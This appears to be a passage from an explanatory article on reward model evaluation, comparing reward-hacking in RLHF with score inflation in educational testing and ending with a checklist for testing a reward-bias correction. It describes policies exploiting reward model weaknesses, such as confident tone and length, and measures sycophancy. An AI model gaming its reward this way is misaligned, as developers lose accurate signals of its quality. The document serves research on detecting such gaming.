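The best predictor of a policy's success was how often its reward model picked the response that people preferred in a pair. The reward model's agreement with people's ranking of whole chatbots predicted almost nothing. A reward model's mistakes can average out when it ranks chatbots, but a policy learns from each one. On difficult prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's ranking of 20 chatbots correlated with the human ranking at 0.95, but it picked the preferred response only 56.6% of the time, and the policy trained with it was among the four that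 showed no improvement.

Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's performance on its weakest category of prompts predicted the trained policy's score better than the reward model's average across categories did. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weakness, which is also the reasoning behind bias substitution. Some of these patterns could be due to chance, since there were only nine reward models and many statistics to choose from.

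Their data also illustrate why agreement with voters is a poor test of a debiased judge. On difficult prompts, a baseline named NaiveVerbosityModel agreed with voters 59.8% of the time, compared with 59.1% for OffsetBias, a reward model trained on data designed to reduce bias. But on questions with verifiable answers, OffsetBias scored 0.64 and the baseline 0.46. The policy trained with OffsetBias ranked fourth of the nine.

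### How testing programs check for inflated scores

Educational testing has a similar problem, because students and teachers adapt to whatever a test rewards. Scores then rise by more than the learning they are supposed to measure, which testing specialists call score inflation. If a test uses the same formats and emphasizes the same topics every year, teachers can coach students for those and neglect the rest of the subject. The education researcher Daniel Koretz has studied score inflation for decades.

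As a remedy, Koretz proposes the self-monitoring assessment, a test that includes some audit items. These cover the same content as the ordinary items but avoid the predictable features that coaching exploits. Suppose that, over several years, the share of correct answers rises from 60% to 75% on the ordinary items and from 55% to 60% on the audit items. The gain on the audit items is only 5 points, against 15 on the ordinary items, so most of the gain on the ordinary items is probably inflation.

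The TriviaQA questions served as audit items in the training experiment. The policy's reward did not depend on them, and they revealed a loss that measuring length could not. In both fields, audit items lose their value once people start optimizing for them. If a developer tries twenty corrections and keeps the one with the best audit results, those results will be too favorable, and only an audit with new items can give a fair estimate.

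The analogy is weaker because teachers have to guess what a future test will reward, while every step of training adjusts the policy according to the score itself. A policy can therefore find weaknesses that no person would think to exploit.

The other difference is that an audit of a policy needs a different measure of quality, such as known correct answers, and not just new questions. New questions can expose coaching because it is often tied to particular kinds of questions. A policy's confident tone carries over to new questions, and the same reward model will still score it highly.

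### A checklist for testing a correction

The following steps are based on the recommendations in *Reward Bias Substitution*, with some additions from the evidence above.

1. **Choose two reference models from different families.** A correction that works for one may fail for the other. Before testing, write down which features are irrelevant and how large a shift in each would matter.
2. **Optimize against both rewards.** For each reference model, use the original and the corrected reward in best-of-N sampling or a short training run. Best-of-N is cheaper, but it can only choose among responses that the reference model already writes. For training, keep β the same and use several random seeds.
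3. **Measure correctness without the reward model.** Use questions with known answers, and include open-ended ones, since multiple-choice questions missed the loss in the experiment. With 1,000 questions per policy and accuracy near 50%, a difference of less than about 4 percentage points could be chance, and variation between training runs adds to that.
4. **Measure length within prompts.** Compare the new responses with those of the reference model too. If they are much shorter, the correction may be too strong.
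5. **Measure confidence.** Ask for a probability with each answer and compare it with actual accuracy. Also count hedges in ordinary responses, where nobody has asked for a number.
6. **Measure sycophancy.** Object to correct answers and see how often the policy abandons them. Include users who propose a wrong answer from the start.
7. **Compare the scale of the rewards.** Calculate their standard deviation on a fixed set of responses before and after the correction. If it has halved, repeat the test with half the β, so that a change in the strength of optimization can't be mistaken for an effect of the correction.
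8. **If quality fell, try a weaker correction.** An improvement at half strength means that the original was too strong. If no strength helps, the feature was probably part of quality, and the developer should reconsider whether it is irrelevant.
9. **Repeat the fit on different data.** Estimate the correction once from responses that people labeled and once from responses that an AI judge labeled. If the two versions lead to different outcomes, report both.

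Passing the check supports only the claim that, with these reference models, quality improved and none of the measured features shifted by more than the stated amount.
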